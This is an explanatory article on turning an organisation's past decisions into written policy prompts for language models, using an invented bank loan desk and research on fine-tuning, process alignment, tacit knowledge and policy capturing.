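# Giving language models an organisation's past decision policies as explicit rules

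## What does it mean to give a model an organisation's past decision policy?

A decision policy is the way a decision-maker turns the facts of a case into a decision, including which facts count and how much. Banks, insurers and public offices all have such policies, partly in manuals and partly in the habits of their staff. Some of these organisations now have decisions made or prepared by a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. They usually want the model to decide as their staff have in the past. One way to do this is to write down the past policy and give the model that text, called a policy prompt, with each new case.

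The example throughout is an invented loan desk at a mid-sized bank. Over ten years, its officers have decided 12,000 applications for consumer loans. Each file records the outcome and some facts about the case, such as the length of the loan or the applicant's time in their current job. Psychologists who study judgment call such a fact a cue. The bank now wants a language model to make the first decision on every new application and an officer to review it.

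### Context and fine-tuning

A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developer sets during training and which then stay fixed. To produce an answer, the model takes in text, called its input or context, and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Everything in the context can affect the result. With only the application in the context, the probability of "refuse" might be 30%. Adding a sentence above it about the bank's caution towards people in new jobs might raise the probability to 90%, although no parameter has changed. If the software leaves that sentence out of the context for the next application, the sentence no longer affects the result.

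Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The bank would train the model further on its files, using an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to make the recorded decision more probable given the facts of each case. Afterwards, the input can be the application alone.

The same information can have different effects depending on whether a model is fine-tuned on it or given it in context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested both methods on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash using made-up facts. In one test, the training sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, and the model then had to supply the name from the description. The fine-tuned model scored near zero, while the model with the whole training set in its context scored close to the maximum. The advantage of context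 was smaller on other tests and almost vanished on questions about categories for which the data held a single fact. Fine-tuning also matched context, and sometimes beat it, once the researchers had a model write out inferences from the data and added these to the training set.

A later comparison was more favourable to fine-tuning. Gummadi and Terzi (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used artificial languages with exact rules and checked whether a model gave valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on strings like those in the training data, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. In-context learning results also varied much more between models. Neither team studied an organisation's decisions, so the lessons for a loan desk are tentative. Fine-tuning may have an advantage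 on routine applications, but probably less of one on unusual ones, and a policy prompt that works with one model needs testing again with another.

### Stated policy and practised policy

"The bank's policy" can mean its stated policy, the one its documents prescribe, or its practised policy, the one its past decisions reveal.

Suppose that, under the rulebook, an officer should approve a loan if the applicant's total monthly repayments, including the new loan, are at most 35% of net income and the applicant has missed no payments in the past 24 months. One file in the archive concerns a loan of €9,000 over 60 months. Total repayments would take 28% of the applicant's income, and there are no missed payments. The applicant has been in their current job for eight months and rents a flat. The officer refused the loan, although it should have been approved under the stated policy.

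The officer's decision was typical of the desk. Of the 50 applications in the archive that combined a term above four years with less than a year in the job, the desk refused 44, and nearly all of them had passed the rulebook's test. Perhaps the officers had seen too many such loans go bad, or perhaps a manager asked for caution after a poor year and nobody updated the manual. Part of the practised policy may also be tacit knowledge, which people act on but cannot, or do not, fully put into words. Whatever the cause, a model that follows the rulebook perfectly will approve loans that this desk has been refusing for years, so the bank has to know whether it is asking for the written policy or the practised one.

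### Four forms of policy prompt

Pasting all 12,000 files into the context is rarely a good answer. Lampinen and colleagues found that material in the context began to interfere as its length grew, and for their largest datasets they supplied only an eighth of the documents. The policy has to come in some shorter form, and there are four main ones. To try them out, the bank can hide the outcome of the €9,000 file and end each prompt with the same line:

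> Application: €9,000 over 60 months. Repayments 28% of net income. No missed payments. 8 months in current job. Tenant. Approve or refuse?

The rulebook is the easiest to supply, because it already exists:

> Approve if total repayments are at most 35% of net income and the applicant has missed no payment in the past 24 months.
> Otherwise refuse.

A model that applies these lines correctly will approve the loan. The prompt contains the stated policy but not anything the officers did beyond it.

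A summary of weights comes from the records instead. An analyst estimates a cue weight for each fact, meaning its influence on past decisions with a direction and a size, and turns the numbers into words:

> At this desk, a long duration and a short time in the current job are strong indicators of refusal. High repayments relative to income are a moderate indicator, and being a tenant is a weak one.

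*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) used this form, with cues graded as strong, moderate or weak. The €9,000 loan now looks like a refusal. But the summary gives no threshold, so a model has to determine how many moderate cues in an applicant's favour outweigh a strong one against.

The bank can also have a language model go through a large sample of the files and write guidance in ordinary prose:

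> Officers are cautious when a long loan depends on a new job.
> For terms above four years, look for at least a year with the current employer, or for savings that would cover several instalments.

Guidance like this can express a combination of facts, which a list of separate weights cannot. It can also include rules the desk never followed. The files in this example hold no information about savings, so the model that wrote the guidance added the last clause based on what a sensible bank would want, and an officer would have to catch it.

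In the last form, software searches the archive for cases similar to the new one and places them in the context as precedents:

> Past case: €8,500 over 60 months, repayments 25% of income, no missed payments, 6 months in job, tenant. Refused.
> Past case: €9,500 over 36 months, repayments 30% of income, no missed payments, 7 months in job, tenant. Approved.

Here nobody has stated the policy. The model has to work out from the precedents that the shorter term made the difference. It might have drawn another conclusion from other precedents, so the result depends heavily on how the software selects them.

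### Alignment with one organisation

In artificial intelligence research, alignment usually means getting a system to act according to human intentions and values. Here it means only fidelity to one organisation's decision policy, so a model can be well aligned with the loan desk even if the desk's policy is foolish or unfair.

The narrower sense corresponds to steerable pluralism, one of three ways *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes for one model to serve people with different values. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable responses, which at the loan desk would mean a memo with the case for approval and the case for refusal. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each response as often as a chosen population would. If seven officers in ten would refuse a loan, it refuses in seven runs out of ten, so the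 applicant's outcome depends on chance. A steerably pluralistic model adopts whichever perspective its user specifies. In the paper's notation, it receives a query $x$ and an attribute $a$ and produces a response $y$ that faithfully reflects $a$. For the bank, $x$ is the application, $a$ is the desk's policy and $y$ is the decision.

The attributes Sorensen and colleagues considered were mostly cultures, schools of thought and particular values. Weller and Barkett applied the idea to organisations, and it fits, with two complications already present in the original paper. First, an attribute that is too broad leads to stereotypes. A model told to decide "like a prudent bank" will reproduce a general notion of prudent banks instead of the habit the bank wanted, which is how this desk treats long loans and new jobs. Second, a precise framework may allow only one faithful answer to a question,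 while a group of people may disagree among themselves. A rulebook is close to a precise framework, while ten years of decisions by a changing staff are closer to the views of a group.

"Faithfully" is also somewhat ambiguous. Sorensen and colleagues count a response as faithful if it "is consistent with, or follows from" the attribute, and these are different requirements. Suppose the model refuses the €9,000 loan, as the officer did, but because the applicant is a tenant. The refusal is consistent with the desk's practice but does not follow from it. It still counts as a success under output accuracy, the share of cases in which the model reaches the recorded decision. But the model would then approve a homeowner with the same long loan and the same new job, whom the desk would have refused, and refuse a tenant with ten years in the job who wants a small 12-month loan, whom the desk would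 have approved.

Process alignment is the measure that catches this. It concerns how closely the model's cue weights match the organisation's, as distinct from how often their decisions agree. Weller and Barkett estimate both sets of weights from decisions on many cases, treat each set as a vector, and take the cosine of the angle between the two. With $o_i$ for the organisation's weight on cue $i$ and $m_i$ for the model's, that is:

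$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i o_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. In an example with three cues (long duration, new job, tenant), a negative weight counts towards refusal. If the desk's weights are (−0.8, −0.6, 0) and the model's are (−0.1, −0.1, −0.9), the cosine is about 0.15, regardless of how many refusals they share.

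Real models can differ in this way and still have similar accuracy. On 600 German consumer-credit records, half of them good risks by the bank's own classification and half bad, Weller and Barkett found that DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%. Their output accuracies were 52.5% and 48.3%. The similarity is less striking than it looks, because on an evenly split set a model that turns down almost everybody will score about 50% without any skill. Still, a bank that looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either model, even though the choice would have made a large difference to its applicants.

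Process alignment is also incomplete, because the cosine compares the proportions between cue weights and leaves out overall strictness. A model could give each fact the same relative weight as the desk does and still refuse far more people, so it makes sense to look at both measures.

### Why text rather than training

*Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build a company's policy into a model by training. The team, at IBM, started from the company's Business Conduct Guidelines, a 46-page document of about 11,500 words containing 306 enforceable policies. They argued that training on the raw text would teach a model the vocabulary of the guidelines but not how to apply them. So they turned passages into sample questions and tasks, had other language models generate 100,000 further examples from these, and kept about 76,000 for training after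 filtering and setting some aside for tests. They also described a second kind of material, short scenarios in which an employee complies with a policy, violates it, or does something that isn't clearly either.

The team then fine-tuned one of IBM's Granite models and compared its answers with those of a version without the fine-tuning. When asked what inside information about an IBM venture fund someone could send to a brother with a start-up, the original model defined inside information, while the fine-tuned model answered that none was permissible. The comparison relies on sample answers like these, so it illustrates the method more than it measures how well the method works. The team turned 11,500 words into 76,000 training examples, whereas a current model could easily fit the whole text in its context. Because the source was a document, the training could convey only IBM's stated policy.

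Text is appealing largely because it avoids this labour. It is also quicker to change. If the bank lowers its limit from 35% to 30% of income, someone edits one number, and the new rule applies to the next application. A fine-tuned model would need new training, and the old files would be poor material for it because they record decisions made under the old limit. A compliance officer can also read a policy prompt line by line and object to a sentence, which nobody can do with billions of parameters, although a readable prompt doesn't prove that the model obeys it.

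The bank pays for the prompt again with every application, so running costs depend on volume. VIPS, a college with online teaching pages on engineering, roughly estimates that a 4,000-token prompt used in 10 million calls comes to 40 billion tokens and costs $40,000 to $400,000, while a light form of fine-tuning costs hundreds of dollars. Training can be cheaper at that scale. But the loan desk handles 1,200 applications a year, and at the same prices its prompt would cost between $5 and $48 annually.

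Many organisations also no longer have a completely free choice between the two approaches. Achintalwar and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that developers can align a model further only if it is open, and OpenAI has since restricted training of its closed models, whose parameters it does not release. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which lists services it is withdrawing, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on its self-serve platform lost the option on 7 May 2026, and active customers can start new training jobs only before 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI has also released a service for the other approach. Its *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a product for questions with bounded answers, which uses text, images and structured data that the customer sends and can cache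 context that stays the same between calls. Tessl, a software company, notes that Google's and Amazon's cloud services still offer training for Gemini and Claude, and that open models are unaffected.

Providers of fine-tuning argue the opposite. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) argues that prompts and retrieved documents "do not change model behavior", and that companies need training to get consistent, policy-compliant output at scale. Microsoft sells such training, and taken literally its claim is wrong, since a sentence in the context can turn an approval into a refusal. The claim is more plausible if it is about consistency, because a policy prompt has to override the model's built-in tendencies for every application. OpenAI is more modest in its developer documentation. It says that fine-tuning is time-consuming but can use more examples than fit in a single context, and that customers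 can combine it with a prompt.

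## Why is part of an organisation's knowledge hard to write down?

A policy prompt can contain only what someone has put into words. The loan officers' caution about long loans and new jobs shows in their decisions but appears nowhere in the manual. The organisation could ask them to write it down, but whether that works depends on why nobody has done so. The officers may have had no time, they may be wrong about their own reasons, or they may have a skill that no description captures. People often call all of this tacit knowledge, although some of it could be written down in an afternoon and some perhaps not at all.

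### Knowledge that nobody has bothered to write

Writing takes time, and the benefit often goes to someone else. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 quotations about how professionals judge work. One, from a 2006 study of software developers by LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, describes useful information that is hard to work out from the code and takes effort to obtain, but that developers very rarely write down once they have it. People also leave some knowledge unwritten on purpose. An officer who writes "we refuse people in new jobs" gives applicants something to contest and makes the officer's own experience easier to replace.

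In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), Cowan, David and Foray argued that much of what others call tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, and that people write it down when the benefit exceeds the cost. They also described a "displaced codebook", a set of written rules that a group has absorbed so well that nobody consults it any more. To a newcomer, the group seems to act on intuition. The loan desk may be such a case, if its habit began with a manager's memo after a poor year. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall replied in 2002 that codifying knowledge usually changes it, and that readers need unwritten knowledge to use the result. Both sides can be right about different parts of a policy, so the argument has to be settled case by case.

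The knowledge missing from written guidelines can be quite ordinary. *Factors influencing prescribing decisions in the treatment of depression* (Smith, Gilhooly and Walker, 2003) examined how 40 Scottish general practitioners would treat the patients in 20 written cases. It used Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge knows a case only through its cues and a researcher infers the weight of each cue from many decisions. The study compared the doctors' combined policy with one derived from the official guidelines. The guidelines gave more weight to how long the symptoms had lasted. The doctors also considered particular symptoms, such as thoughts of suicide and disturbed sleep, and the treatment the patient preferred. They prescribed antidepressants more often than the guidelines recommended.

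Nothing on that list is hard to put into words. Some doctors also knew that they disagreed with the guidelines. In *Clinical guidelines on depression*, Smith, Walker and Gilhooly (2004) interviewed eleven general practitioners from an earlier questionnaire study. Several rejected some recommendations, and some found the guidelines too inflexible. A difference between stated and practised policy is therefore poor evidence of tacit knowledge. The 2003 study also found considerable variation between doctors, so the combined policy may not describe any one of them. Someone writing it down would have to decide whose practice to record.

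### Wrong accounts of one's own reasons

A loan officer who has the time and is willing to write down their policy may still get it wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a general theory of what would plausibly influence someone, much as an onlooker would. The experiment is an imperfect guide to professional judgment, because shoppers choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to report, whereas loan applications do differ.

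Research on cue weights, the importance people give to each piece of information when they make a judgement, is closer to what a loan officer does. A researcher asks a person to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, estimates the actual weights from that person's decisions, and compares the two. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971 and found that people tended to overstate the weight they gave minor cues and understate how much they relied on a few major ones. In a 1972 study of thirteen stockbrokers by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, those with longer careers were less accurate about their own weights. Thirteen people are too few to establish that experience reduces insight, but the result is a reason not to rely simply on asking the most senior officer.

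Part of the mismatch may come from the statistical method. If two cues usually occur together, such as youth and a short time in the job, it cannot separate their effects well, and the officer's account may be better than the estimate. People can also recognise a policy that they cannot describe. Reilly and Doherty reported in 1989 that many students could pick their own estimated weights out of a set that included other people's. The bank could therefore estimate the weights first and show them to the officers, who may be better at correcting a draft than at writing one.

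Reasons already in the files need the same caution. Spangher and colleagues quote the American judge Joseph Hutcheson, who wrote in 1929 that a judge decides by "hunching" and that the reasoning appears only in the opinion. If a loan officer decides first and fills in the "reason" box afterwards, the officer may write whatever will satisfy the bank's auditors.

### Skills without words

The best-known statement of a stronger claim comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick a familiar face out of thousands but usually cannot say how. Polanyi noted that the police could get much of this knowledge from a witness by offering pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. A better medium can evidently help people express some of what seems inexpressible, but the witness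 still cannot explain how they match the pictures to the face they remember.

Polanyi's earlier example of cycling, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), shows that a correct description may not be a usable instruction. A cyclist keeps balance by steering into the fall. For a given lean, the curvature of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. This rule is correct, but cyclists do not know it, and learning it does not help anyone to ride.

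A decision made from documents alone needs little of this kind of skill. The skill may matter more if the officer meets the applicant and notices that they hesitate when asked about debts. If the officer doesn't record that impression in the file, no method that works from the files can recover it, so fine-tuning has no advantage over a policy prompt in this respect.

The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka was more optimistic about putting skill into words. His *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation* (1994) describes four ways knowledge moves through a company. In socialisation, an apprentice picks up a skill by working beside a master. In externalisation, people turn what they know tacitly into explicit concepts, often by starting with a metaphor and refining it in discussion until it becomes a model that others can use. In combination, people join pieces of explicit knowledge,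 for example by compiling a manual from several reports. In internalisation, they practise what the manual describes until it becomes habit.

Nonaka illustrated this kind of knowledge in a 1991 article with the example of a bread machine. A developer at the Japanese company Matsushita trained with a hotel's head baker and noticed the distinctive way he stretched the dough. She and the engineers then spent about a year finding a design that reproduced the effect, using special ribs inside the machine. On this account, a questionnaire could not have captured the baker's technique, so someone had to learn the work, propose a description and test it against the result. Ribeiro and Collins objected in *The Bread-Making Machine* (2007) that the baker's skill never went into the machine. They argued that the engineers had found another way to knead, and that people using the machine at home supplied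 the judgment it lacked. A bank might accept a similar substitute for its own policy, as long as it led to the same decisions for similar reasons.

### Rules for applying rules

Suppose the bank adds a line to its manual: "Approve only if employment is stable." A nurse on her third one-year contract with the same hospital then applies. The bank can add a rule that renewed contracts count as stable, but someone must then decide whether a contract that began after a two-month break is a renewal.

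Gilbert Ryle used this kind of regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that intelligent action always consists of consulting a rule and then following it. A person can choose and apply a rule well or badly. If doing this well required consulting another rule, applying that rule well would require yet another, and nobody would ever act. At some point people must know how to go on without consulting a rule. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a pupil who learns to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is doing the same as before. His teacher can restate the rule, but he can misunderstand the restatement too. On a common reading, the pupil is wrong because his answers don't fit the practice of people who add.

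The same looseness affects anyone who tries to infer a rule from past behaviour. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour may fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears and a rule about slitted and round pupils equally well, until someone shows it a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils. At the loan desk, one analyst might propose that officers refuse a loan if the term exceeds four years and the applicant has been in the job for less than a year. Another might propose that they refuse if the term is more than four times as long as the applicant's time in the job. Both rules fit the refusal of the 60-month loan to someone eight months into a job. The second rule would also have refused a 36-month loan to someone seven months into a job, but the archive shows that officers approved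 it. Without that case, the desk's practice would have seemed to support both rules.

Written codes leave room for interpretation in practice. Spangher and colleagues describe research by Daniel Ho, one of their co-authors, in which food-safety inspectors applying the same code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. The regress argument applies to all rules, but it matters far more for some than for others. The historian Lorraine Daston distinguishes thin rules, which specify everything, from thick rules, which rely on the reader's experience. "At most 35% of net income" is fairly thin once the bank has defined income. "Stable employment" is thick, so a bank that wants the term applied in its own sense has to supply examples or definitions.

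### Knowledge that belongs to a group

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that some knowledge is hard to write down because no single person holds it. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken because people keep secrets or assume that others already know it, and people could make any given piece of it explicit. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thought collective tacit knowledge was the hardest to transfer. To ride in traffic, for example, a cyclist must also know what drivers in that town expect and what a glance at a junction means. These conventions belong to a society and keep changing, and people keep up with them by taking part.

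A lending desk may have a similar convention about what a "normal" application looks like. New officers learn it from colleagues' remarks and from corrections to their files, and it changes with the local economy. Someone can write down the convention as it stands that day, but somebody who still takes part in the work then needs to keep the text up to date. That may be difficult if the model has replaced the people who did the work.

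### The expert-system bottleneck

Computer scientists met these obstacles when they built expert systems, programs that reasoned with explicit rules taken from specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules about bacterial infections and antibiotics. To get such rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote down a rule, ran the program on a case and, if the answer was wrong, asked the expert why. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the field. The rules also needed constant upkeep. Digital Equipment Corporation's system for configuring computers grew from several hundred rules to many thousands as the products changed.

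Rules could capture a great deal of experts' knowledge in a narrow field if people spent years on them. In a 1979 evaluation on meningitis cases, outside specialists rated the treatments recommended by MYCIN, a rule-based program, at least as highly as those of Stanford's faculty.

Language models remove part of the difficulty. They can do much of the interviewing and drafting, and they can interpret thick rules. An expert system could not interpret "stable employment" beyond what its own rules specified, while a language model has learned a usual meaning from its training text. Budding argues that such learning can amount to tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, where a system contains no written rule but an internal structure that a rule describes causes its behaviour. She considers the evidence for such knowledge in current models preliminary. Even if they have it,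 it comes from text in general, so a model may fill the gaps in a bank's manual with what "stable" means elsewhere.

### How much do stated criteria leave out?

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of a practised policy is lost when someone puts it into words. Their dataset has 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments, with 42 prediction tasks in coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. The judgments come from real records, such as editors' choices, paper acceptances and readers' votes. In that respect the study resembles work on an organisation's archive, although it covers no lending decisions and the people were judging writing.

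For each task, the team compared three models of the judgments. The simplest uses only mechanical checks by programs, such as whether software passes its tests. The second adds criteria in ordinary language, such as whether every step in a proof has a justification. A language model scores each text on each criterion, and another model learns how to combine the scores. For the full model, the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model directly on the texts and their outcomes, and one version also used the criterion scores. The three are meant to be nested, since a program is a special case of a statement in words, and a statement in words can carry no more information than the data behind it.

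The team scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus that of the criteria model. To compare tasks, the team also calculated what share of the predictable preference the criteria recover:

$$\text{articulable share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

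For votes on short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the share is 0.165/0.292, or about 57%.

A gap could simply mean that nobody had found the right criteria. The team drew on 53,413 existing criteria from rubrics and professional guidance, and used four automatic methods to propose more from examples. They then estimated the value of what was still missing with a technique that ecologists use to count unseen species. If most of the animals in the latest catch belong to known species, few species remain to be found. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of the last round's proposals that were new and $G$ the improvement in AUC from that round. The estimated bound on the undiscovered value is

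$$G\,\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

If 40% of proposals were new and the round added 0.010, the criteria still to be found would add at most about 0.007. This estimate assumes that searches find the more valuable criteria first, so one rare but important criterion could make it too low. When the team cut earlier searches short at 30 points, the later gains never exceeded the bound. On story votes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at 0.668. On five other tasks the bound exceeded 0.05, so further searching could still narrow those gaps noticeably.

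The criteria recovered at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Single tasks can differ from their domain's figure. For votes on mathematics answers, for example, the criteria missed 26%. The introduction also calls humour "highly articulable", which mostly fits the task figures even though humour is in the lower group. The five humour tasks with usable results average about 83%, at the top of that group, and range from 68% to 96%. Humour stands out more for how little of it a program can check.

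The full comparison was possible for 28 of the tasks. Across these, the gap grew with the number of people whose judgments went into each outcome (rank correlation ρ = 0.46, p = 0.016), as one would expect if Collins is right about collective knowledge. But the relation is modest, and most of the variation between tasks has some other source. The gap may also grow because a large group can contain several smaller ones with different policies. When the team pooled the decisions of moderators on four long-form discussion forums, the criteria reached only 0.606, but when it fitted the same criteria to each forum separately, they reached between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of what had seemed impossible to write down was disagreement about which criteria mattered. The team found no such improvement when it split eight other tasks by subfield, but a bank with several branches should still check whether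 their policies differ before concluding that its officers' judgment can't be written down.

### Decisions by gatekeepers

The tasks where someone accepts or rejects each submission are the closest to an organisation's decisions. The table gives AUCs from Spangher and colleagues and the share calculated from them.

| Decision | Programs only | With stated criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
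|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference accepts a paper | not reported | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Maintainer merges a code change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Publisher accepts a manuscript | 0.612 | 0.744 | 0.792 | 84% |
| Agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| News outlet picks up a press release | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The result for code changes is provisional because one of the models behind it did not follow the standard recipe, and the publisher's decisions cover only 726 manuscripts. Patents would have been a particularly useful comparison because examiners apply a written legal standard. The paper's abstract lists patents among the domains with a gap, but the team withdrew that result after discovering a leak. The material given to the models included the examiner's key reference for one outcome but not the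 other, so the models could partly infer the answer from it.

The gap for papers, the widest in the table, is also unresolved. The full model had access to features that the team considered irrelevant to quality, such as unidiomatic English or a link to computer code in the abstract. After a statistical correction for these features, its AUC fell to 0.654, slightly below the criteria's AUC. The correction was deliberately harsh and may also have removed signs of real quality. If an organisation's reviewers do mark down clumsy English, that habit is part of the policy they practise, whether or not it should be.

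Reviewers also evidently got something from the papers that the full model, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on past decisions, did not. The average recommendation from a random half of a paper's reviewers predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model.

### What happens when stated criteria do the choosing

A gap in AUC matters if it leads to different choices. Spangher and colleagues had the criteria model and the full model each pick one candidate from groups in which people had already made a choice. On 992 mathematics questions, the full model picked an accepted answer 57% of the time and the criteria model 50%. The full model did better on 13 of 16 tasks, including some where the comparison used pairs.

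The team also asked whether selecting texts by stated criteria pushes out the preferences that the criteria miss. They had both models rank pools of machine-written and human texts. According to the main text, the full model's favourite ranked at about the 70th percentile under the criteria model, while the criteria model's favourite ranked at only about the 60th percentile under the full model. The team interprets this as a loss of tacit preference, since a text that satisfies the full model usually meets the criteria too, but the reverse is less often true.

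In the appendix, the difference is much smaller, 71st against 69th percentile over 852 pools, and the order was reversed on mathematics answers. No humans judged these pools, so it is unclear which model was right, and the team did not train a model towards the criteria to see what it would lose. The direction is plausible, but there is little evidence of a substantial loss.

### What else could produce a gap

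Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge in the sense that a person holds it. They measured how much better one kind of model predicts than another, then tried to rule out other explanations. Better prompts for the language model that scores the criteria added at most 0.05, and other ways of combining the scores added almost nothing. They could not rule out some other explanations. For story votes, the time and position of a post predicted success better than the full model did, and controlling for them reduced the gap considerably. For press releases, a full model trained on data up to 2021 did worse than the criteria on releases from the next two years, so some of its advantage came from knowledge that went out of date.

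The criteria may also have been too weak. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and a good editor or loan officer might include something that the automatic search missed.

One experiment suggests that stating the rule is often harder than describing the case. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how readers had voted. A model trained on these descriptions reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the full stories and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the criteria and the full stories, provided that a model learned from past outcomes how to interpret them.

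The bank could run a similar test on its 12,000 files by fine-tuning one model on most of them, fitting another to the officers' written criteria, and comparing both on the rest. Spangher and colleagues recommend such measurements and think that prompts and rubrics will probably be enough where the gap between the two models is small. They add that a small gap can still matter if the candidates are close together. For the bank, those are the applications near the line between approval and refusal, where officers are also most likely to disagree.

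## How are past decisions turned into written rules?

The loan officers may be unable to describe their policy accurately, but somebody else can work it out from their 12,000 past decisions. Psychologists have done this with statistics for decades and call the method policy capturing. A bank can now also have a language model read the files and write down the rules, or interview the officers.

### The lens model

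Policy capturing grew out of Brunswik's lens model. Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, made the model a framework for studying clinical judgment, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. In 1955 he applied it to psychologists who predicted people's IQ from inkblot tests, according to *Error Parsing*, a paper on the analysis of judgments.

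The cues sit in the middle, like a lens between the judge and something the judge cannot see directly. A loan officer cannot see whether an applicant will repay and has to infer it from the file. A researcher fits one equation that relates the cues to the officer's judgments, and another that relates the same cues to what actually happened:

$$Y_s = \sum_j \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s \qquad\qquad Y_e = \sum_j \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e$$

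Here $X_j$ is the value of cue $j$, $Y_s$ is the judgment, $Y_e$ is the outcome, each $\beta$ is a weight, and each $\varepsilon$ is whatever the cues leave unexplained. The judge's accuracy $r_a$, the correlation between judgment and outcome, then breaks down as follows:

$$r_a = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

$R_e$ measures how well the cues predict the outcome, and $R_s$ measures how consistently the judge follows their own equation. $G$ is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. $C$ is the correlation between the parts that the two equations leave unexplained, and it can rise above zero if officers respond to something relevant that the researcher left out.

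*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. Mean accuracy was 0.55 and mean consistency 0.80. If the judges had applied their own weights without lapses, their calculated mean accuracy would have been 0.64. A rule extracted from people's decisions can therefore do better than the people. No written policy will reproduce every decision in an archive, because some decisions reflect an officer's lapses more than the desk's policy.

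Weller and Barkett compare an organisation with a language model by using the organisation's past decisions in place of the outcome and the language model in place of the judge. A bank, for example, can then make the comparison without knowing which borrowers repaid.

### From files to cue weights

The bank's car-loan desk is a smaller example than the main loan desk. All its loans run for 48 months, and its files contain only three cues: missed payments in the past two years, the debt ratio (monthly repayments as a share of net income) and time in the current job.

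The analyst first codes the cues, which means recording each fact in each file as a number. A category such as housing becomes several yes-or-no columns, one for tenants, one for owners and so on. Free text takes more work. Weller and Barkett had GPT-5.4-mini mark 45 yes-or-no features, such as kinds of delay, in 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions on the right to a fair trial. The model followed a codebook based on the case law. Coding mistakes carry over into the weights.

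Next, the analyst standardises each cue by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. If applicants have held their jobs for six years on average, with a standard deviation of four years, an applicant with two years gets a value of −1. Without this step, the weight on job tenure would change if the bank counted months instead of years.

The analyst then fits a logistic regression, an equation that turns the standardised cues $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ into a probability of approval:

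$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + b_3 z_3)}}$$

The software looks for the weights $b_1$ to $b_3$ and the intercept $b_0$ that make the recorded decisions most probable. Weller and Barkett used the ridge version, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps a few unusual files from producing very large weights.

Suppose the weights come out as −2.0 for missed payments, −1.0 for the debt ratio and 0.5 for job tenure. One standard deviation more in missed payments then multiplies the odds of approval by $e^{-2.0}$, or about 0.14, if the other cues stay the same. The same step in the debt ratio multiplies them by 0.37, and in job tenure by 1.65. In words:

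> At this desk, missed payments are a strong indicator of refusal.
> A high debt ratio is a moderate indicator of refusal.
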